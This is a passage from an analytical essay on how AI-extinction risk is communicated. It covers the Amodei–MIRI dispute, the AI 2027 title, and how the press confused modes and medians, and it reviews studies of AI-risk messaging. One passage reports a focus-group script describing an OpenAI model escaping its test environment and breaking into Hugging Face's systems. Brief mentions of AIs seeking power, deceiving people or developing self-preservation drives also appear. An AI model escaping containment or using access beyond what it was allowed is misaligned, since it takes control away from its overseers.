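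Later in the essay, Amodei describes a more specific view that is closer to the book's thesis: that training will inevitably lead powerful AIs to seek power or deceive people. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that nobody can predict what goals training will produce, and Amodei shares that worry. He suggests, for example, that an AI might decide it is playing a video game that it can win only by exterminating humanity. He considers misalignment a real risk but denies that general arguments show it is even probable. So the two sides differ more in how confident they are than in what they think could go wrong. A LessWrong commenter who rejected the charge of strawmanning was defending a different passage, where Amodei says the pessimists' argument assumes that an AI will pursue one narrow goal.

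Others objected to the label itself. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called "doomerism" a slur, or at least a personal attack, that lowers the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei. Shapira and Harlan Stewart, who also works in communications at MIRI, discussed the "inevitability" strawman in Amodei's essay on Shapira's show. If an AI company's chief executive calls some of the people who worry about AI "quasi-religious", researchers may think less of them without reading what they wrote. So Amodei may have added to the loss of respect he was complaining about.

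Bensinger thinks the more serious problem is excessive calm. Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but only when an interviewer asked him for a number. Bensinger doubts that outsiders know what the phrase means. He also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who worried that people skimming the essay would miss how much Amodei thinks is at stake. Greenblatt wrote that a substantial chance of most humans being killed "should be jarring". Bensinger thinks suggesting that everything is under control is much more dangerous than an ordinary risk to a company's reputation. He adds that Amodei's doubts about cooperation with China could be self-fulfilling too.

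Amodei sells AI and Bensinger works for MIRI, so neither is a neutral judge of what sounds reasonable. Amodei worries that politicians and experts will stop listening to anything that sounds like a cult, while Bensinger worries that people will take a company's calm tone as a sign that nothing unusual is happening. The plain statement suggested earlier for a speaker who puts the risk at 25% should avoid both problems.

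### A title with a year in it

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a bold claim that could later embarrass the field. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, companies build a superintelligence in 2027.

The AI 2027 team held a survey to choose the scenario's title. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He thought his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 looks like", had held up well, and he saw the new project as a way of finishing that story. Colleagues had also persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. He now thinks only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". One reader disagreed that it would have been better, because the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what a superintelligence is like.

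The year came from Kokotajlo's own forecast. In January 2024, when the team started its first draft, he thought there was an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. AGI here means roughly an AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental work. By publication, he had moved his even-chance date to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

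*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a footnote on the scenario's front page in which the team acknowledged that its median was somewhat later than the story and that the story showed "something like our mode", the single most likely year. Many people who saw the title would never have read the footnote, and some who did may not have known how a mode differs from a median.

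### How the likeliest year can be unlikely

An invented forecast shows how far apart the two can be.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The mode is 2027, as long as no later year has a chance above 18%. The median is 2029, because the total first passes 50% that year. The forecaster could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there was a 72% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

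A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median could write that the forecaster now expected AGI two years later, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

Forecasts also tend to move later as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining possibilities originally had a total chance of 72%, so the new median is the date by which half of that, 36%, has accumulated. The years 2028 and 2029 account for only 25%, so the median moves beyond 2029. Anyone who started with this forecast and reasoned correctly would make the same change, though critics might say that the forecaster keeps pushing the date back.

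### The "delay"

Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several news outlets covered it as a delay to the predicted end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline".

Inc's headline got even the scenario's plot wrong. Superintelligence arrives in 2027, but the AIs kill nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

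In January 2026 the team published a correction, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It lists three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind.
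- The same four papers treated the forecast shown on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's assumptions.

The team accepted some responsibility for the second error because it had never displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The new figure was also hard to interpret because it was the result when every assumption took its median value, which can differ greatly from the model's median result.

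Suppose AI must pass through two independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a model that adds the medians gives two years. But the chance that both stages are quick is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The median total is 11 years, which happens when one stage is quick and the other slow. A newspaper can hardly explain this in a headline, so whoever publishes a number needs to choose one that readers will understand correctly.

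The forecasts had moved later, though by less than some of the coverage suggested. The table shows the two authors' median forecasts for AGI, which they compiled later.

| When they held the view | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

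Lifland's forecast date for AGI moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and the scenario's publication. After that, it moved later by about four years. Kokotajlo's date was around 2070, judging from a related forecast he made in 2018. Both still expected AGI far sooner than they once had, but someone who read only about the delay would think they were retreating from an alarming view.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his median forecast was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The team later added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. It published another update in April 2026, so even an accurate news story about the team's forecasts can be out of date within months.

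These corrections were honest and fairly quick, but they probably reached far fewer people than the headlines. One LessWrong user suggested the team loudly rename the scenario something like "If AI was 2027". The user expected some people to mock this as backing down, but thought that visibly keeping up with the evidence would earn more trust in the long run.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The harshest criticism of the title came from Yudkowsky, who is known for strong claims himself. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to check his view that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had badly misjudged when AI would become dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people can also expect AI too soon, and gave *AI 2027* as an example. Yudkowsky replied that he had shaken his head at the title when he saw it, and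 called it "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the team had gained some short-term attention in a way that hurt more cooperative people.

Yudkowsky hadn't complained about the title at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo was surprised, and said he was fairly confident that the team would have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, before it had a title. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

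Other participants defended the title. One argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so others can take the forecast seriously and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. This is a good reason to publish a forecast, but a weaker reason to choose a title that gives the most likely year and omits the uncertainty. Another participant thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, which seems plausible, although nobody tested the titles on the public.

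A third participant thought the team's dates were too early but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that people won't hold the year against the team if, by the end of 2027, AI has advanced so far that nobody expects it to remain a "normal technology", and that if AI hasn't advanced that far, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

The first half of this seems right. If an AI is doing most of a company's research in December 2027, few people will care that the scenario was off by a year or two. The second half is less convincing, because a later date would have given the team more time. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even 2030 sounds extremely soon to most people, so a title with a later year would have stayed relevant longer without seeming less urgent. But if AI progress stalls for a decade, "AI 2030" will look almost as foolish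 as "AI 2027".

How much trust the team loses will also depend on what people think it predicted. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters know what they are doing. If they do, the invented forecast above is right and 2027 has a 72% chance of ending without AGI, and if they don't, the chance is 99%. By Bayes's rule, a 2027 without AGI should lower the reader's confidence in the forecasters from 50% to 42%. But suppose the reader saw only a headline and believes they gave a 95% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A year without AGI then had only a 5% chance if they knew what they were doing, so the reader's confidence should fall to about 5%.

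On these numbers, nearly all of the damage comes from leaving out the uncertainty rather than from the date. The effect on readers' trust is also the same whether the forecasters or the newspapers left it out.

### What false alarms do

Psychologists have studied false alarms mainly with weather warnings, which people can check the next morning. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer recommended when to salt, and it raised more false alarms for some groups than for others.

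People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

This finding is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, because it suggests that a few false alarms needn't destroy trust and that giving odds helps people make sense of a warning that doesn't come true. If a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of frost and no frost comes, nobody has much reason to complain. But the participants saw many forecasts and results, so they could learn how reliable the advice was. The public will see only a few prominent forecasts of AI catastrophe, and people who feel misled can ignore the next one without immediate consequences.

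Climate change offers a closer comparison. In *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Forty-eight of the predicted dates had passed, and roughly four in ten of the forecasts had mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck worried that failed predictions like these make people less likely to believe sound climate science.

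We can't tell from a list of failed climate predictions how many people lost trust because of them, and someone who already dismissed climate change may simply have found them convenient to quote. Still, a field can accumulate failed predictions that most of its researchers had nothing to do with, and one LessWrong commenter feared the same for AI. If today's language models don't lead to superintelligence, the commenter worried, people could reasonably accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf, even if the real danger were only five or fifteen years further away.

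That commenter wished that someone prominent would publicly say both that superintelligence is probably far off and that building it would kill everyone. If predictions that it would arrive soon failed, that person might still have some credibility. The commenter wasn't sure that reputations work this way, and the public may not distinguish between people who all warn about the same thing. But journalists could at least interview someone whose forecast hadn't failed.

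### Warnings without a date

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem because its thesis applies whenever someone builds a superintelligence. If 2027 or 2040 passes without one, that won't prove the thesis wrong.

The same feature gives sceptics reason to be suspicious, because the thesis could be false and still never fail a test. It is also easy to put off acting on an undated warning. A legislator told that a bridge will collapse someday may leave it to a successor, but will probably close it if told that it has a 10% chance of collapsing this year.

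People who avoid giving dates can imply them by accident. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic reminded Yudkowsky that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022, he had tweeted that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which the critic took to imply a median date of about 2028. Yudkowsky maintained that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong. That is reasonable advice, but his opponents will remember the bet if 2030 comes without a catastrophe.

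A forecast that puts AI too far in the future can also be embarrassing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of 2050 for AI that transforms the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky considers her method obviously wrong and blames the organization for relying on it. If he is right, the field lost years of preparation because of a date that sounded cautious, and that may be worse than being mocked in a few headlines.

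Dates can also earn trust. Kokotajlo's 2021 post impressed people because he predicted what would happen in particular years, and readers could later compare his predictions with events. The smaller predictions that come with a forecast of extinction can earn trust in the same way, though the forecast itself can't. Lifland says, for instance, that in the scenario AIs make software progress in AI research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and come close to fully automating coding in early 2027. Readers can check claims like these while there is still time to act on them, and the claims are better evidence of whether the forecasters understand AI than the year in the title is.

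## What tests of AI-risk messages have found

Most of the experiments on stories, fear and doubt used messages about health, climate or politics, and people may react differently to warnings about AI. Several researchers have tested messages about AI, but they mostly asked whether a warning changes opinions at all, which is easier to find out than whether a blunt warning works better than a careful one.

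### A sober text and a vivid one

An experiment on AI experts comes closest to comparing the two styles. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

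| Author | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook | A summary of the case for worrying about misalignment |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | An emotional scenario set in the near future, from *Situational Awareness* |
| Bill Joy, a computer scientist | A well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies |
| Will Knight, a journalist | A WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which doesn't mention extinction |

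The experts' concern rose only slightly after the readings, and Field found no significant difference between the texts' effects, even between those of Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article. The experts did find Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the warnings.

Field suspects that experts have settled worldviews that a short text can't shift. But the experiment was too small to detect any but a large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, and stories on other subjects typically have an effect of about 0.3. Asking the same questions before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough.

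Russell's higher rating isn't clear evidence for a sober style either, because the texts differed in much more than vividness. Russell is far more eminent than Aschenbrenner, which may have made his text more convincing. He also explains why an AI's goals might not match ours, while Aschenbrenner extrapolates from recent progress. One respondent complained about people who "extrapolate naively from a graph", and would presumably have disliked Aschenbrenner's argument however plainly it was written. Another did object to style, complaining of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A fairer test would give experts two versions of one argument by the same author.

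The survey also offers some evidence about jargon. Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", and those who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field concludes that communicators should begin by teaching experts AI safety concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Also, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. Many experts can evidently accept the idea without knowing its name, as advocates of a simpler pitch would expect.

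### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of the physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys the audience took before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

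The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. A median can rise by a whole range when only a few people choose a higher one. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

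| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard the arguments before changed their views less. Earlier, worse versions may have made them resistant, or they may already have known most of what Soares had to say. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because nobody controlled what people had heard beforehand. The fall among experts comes from two people.

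Newcomers, who had known little about the subject an hour earlier, also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Readers of easy medical articles also became surer of their judgement, so communicators shouldn't assume that a confident newcomer understands the problem well.

The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about AI, or because they felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results. Because the audience heard a blunt thesis together with objections to it, nobody can tell whether the bluntness helped.

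Wilson ran a pilot study with a shorter message, a three-minute article built on Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell which candidates are honest. After reading the article, 52% of people became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. To learn what the analogy contributed, Wilson would have to compare these readers with others who read the same case without it.

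### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), provides much stronger evidence that warnings can change beliefs. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

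The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The result was less certain when the question used a ten-point scale. The increases were small, but participants had read only a few lines.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common criticism of the AI safety community, that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines expected the effects of present harms to be somewhat less serious, but that didn't happen in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, points out that governments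 and funders might still be distracted even if ordinary readers aren't.

Because every headline imitated the same newspaper, the experiments can't show whether a poster reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" would have done better or worse.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. The experiment mainly tested wording that makes AI sound human, but the researchers also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One included a warning that AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

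Hou and colleagues found that after reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the results fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. But the result for whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. A frightening text may therefore lower people's opinion of AI in general without persuading them of its central claim.

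The Doomsday results come from comparing one group with itself, a weakness they share with the Harvard survey. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the packet, and they gave everyone the questions in the same order. If the later questions on testing happened to invite more doubt, that would look like an effect of the packet. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

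In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI. One version described how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and another described "the mechanisms behind them". The choice of wording had little or no effect on most opinions. This suggests that what a text claims matters more than whether it makes AI sound human, though this might not hold for warnings.

### Which danger to mention

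Some communicators think messages about AI risk shouldn't lead with extinction, however carefully they are worded. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and hope that worry about these will lead people to demand laws that also reduce the larger risks.

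In one study, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Theme mattered more than style. One of the least popular messages was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

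This is useful for choosing a subject that people already care about, but it doesn't show which message changes minds. People may pick a message because they already agreed with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs raises the share of worried people from 60% to 62%, while one about extinction raises it from 20% to 30%. Most people would probably still call the first more compelling, although the second persuaded five times as many. The method also ranks messages only against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six work well.

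The survey also did not test whether reminders of death make people defensive. Research on fear in health campaigns gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the most frightening messages did no worse than moderate ones.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a way of combining present and future dangers. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups where conservatives and liberals reacted to a script as they heard it. The script began with familiar complaints about jobs, children and data centres, went on to catastrophe, and ended with regulations. In the first round, in July 2026, the part about catastrophe used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as support. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

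In August, Engagious tested a message that cited a real event instead of the three executives. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe seemed plausible to them, whereas earlier groups had suspected fearmongering.

In these groups, an AI's behaviour was more persuasive than warnings from executives with an interest in denying the danger. But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. The news had also changed by August, so a July audience might have reacted differently to the same script. One change between rounds was that the second script admitted the danger sounds like science fiction. People then mentioned *Terminator* and *2001* but didn't seem to take the subject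 less seriously, which mildly supports communicators who don't mind the comparison.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included safety tests by the Department of Energy and a compulsory "kill switch", but not a worldwide ban on superintelligence. To win support for modest measures like these six, campaigners may not need to convince people first that AI could cause extinction.

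### Making a risk feel close

A story can also make the listener a character. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives, begins a story in which a policy failure affects them, and suggests phrases as they continue it. The researchers tested it on cuts to science funding and cyberattacks against satellites. Like an AI takeover, both are distant from most people's experience, though neither is a risk from AI.

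For each topic, researchers randomly assigned around 900 to 1,000 people to write a personal story with the system, read an expert's story, or use the system to write about something unrelated. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How close the risk felt, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
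| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, which could be chance | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but changed policy views much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides Americans less. They had also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, which may explain part of the gap. The parents who read letters from 2050 felt more empathy but didn't support climate policies more, so making a distant problem feel close doesn't always change what people support.

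The personal stories generally had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject, as Soares's talk did. That might make them useful for introducing newcomers to AI risk. But each story took participants about six minutes to write, and few people would do that without payment. The participants' stories also differed from the expert's in more than personal detail. In the funding experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist, while the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

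Stories may also help people think of dangers for themselves. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares how people listed possible harms with and without stories. Those without a story mostly named three kinds of harm, including loss of privacy. Their answers were as varied as if spread evenly over five categories, compared with about eight for people who had only read stories and 13 for those who had also discussed them. These were ordinary harms from medical software, not extinction, but the result supports the idea that an example can help people who can't picture how AI might hurt anyone. It also suggests that people benefit a good deal from discussion, which is hard to provide in a video.

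### Adding the other side

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that including the best objections to a case, as careful communicators often want to do, may make it less persuasive. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments about AI risk. When counterarguments were included, people lowered their estimates of the danger more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%.

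PulseAugur's account is a short machine-written summary, so these figures deserve less weight than the others. If they are right, including objections can turn a slight gain into a slight loss. That wouldn't make including them a mistake, though it may discourage advocates. If the objections are good, people who hear them *should* become less worried than people who hear only one side. At Harvard, where Kestin also raised counterarguments, estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

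This survey can't show what hedging does, because a counterargument is different from a hedge or a caveat. Someone who says "I'd put the chance at one in four" admits doubt without giving the listener a reason to reject the claim. People's answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. When the whole effect is around 1%, the answer format could easily matter more than the arguments.

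### Can communicators tell what will work?

Both camps rely heavily on their sense of how audiences react. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals can reliably predict those reactions. People who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, as did members of the public. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Both groups performed "barely better than chance", according to a line from the paper quoted in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*

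MIRI's confidence in blunt warnings and the incrementalists' fear of them both depend on predictions about which messages persuade, and most of the people making those predictions have less experience than a professional campaigner. The research doesn't show that either camp is wrong, but it does mean that an experienced communicator's strong feeling about a slogan is very weak evidence, as is a critic's certainty that a book's title will backfire.

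In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that how persuasive a message seems is rarely related to how much it changes attitudes. Asking the public which messages it finds persuasive is therefore an unreliable way to identify effective ones. This is another reason to be cautious about the low ranking of extinction in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues.

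Both findings are about persuading the general public on political issues. A lobbyist who has met a senator twenty times may predict the senator's reaction quite well.

Chen and colleagues also show why the timing of measurement matters. They had people watch a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video immediately raised support for pro-immigrant policies by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and a little over half of that increase, 0.20 points, remained five weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same session as the message. If the effects of AI warnings fade at the same rate, a 0.25-point increase from reading headlines would shrink to about 0.14 points in five weeks.

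Broockman and colleagues recommend running experiments instead of relying on experts' forecasts. An experiment on the dispute over style needn't be very expensive. Researchers could write eight versions of one warning, covering every combination of short or long, vivid or abstract, and confident or hedged. Every participant would count in all three comparisons, because half would see a vivid version and half an abstract one, and likewise for the other two choices. About 3,100 participants, roughly as many as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations for each choice.

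The existing studies mostly varied something else, such as the subject of the message, or varied several things at once.

| Study | Varied length? | Varied vividness? | Varied confidence? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Not deliberately | Yes, along with author, subject and argument | Not deliberately | Agreement with nine statements about AI; how convincing the text seemed |
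| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | Perceived risk, confidence and priority |
| Wilson | No | No | No | Concern and support for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No | No | Ratings of catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | No | No | No | Views of AI's social effects, safety testing, human control, jobs and responsibility |
| Hou and colleagues, main experiment | No | Only through human-sounding words | No | The same |
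| Trippenbach and colleagues | No, kept similar | Partly, since some messages told stories | No | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
| Engagious | Not deliberately | Yes, by replacing warnings with a real event, along with other changes | No | Reactions in focus groups |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, not about AI risk | No | Yes, through personal stories | No | How close the risk felt; support for policies |
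| AI Impacts survey | Probably, since counterarguments add words | No | Partly, through counterarguments | Perceived risk |
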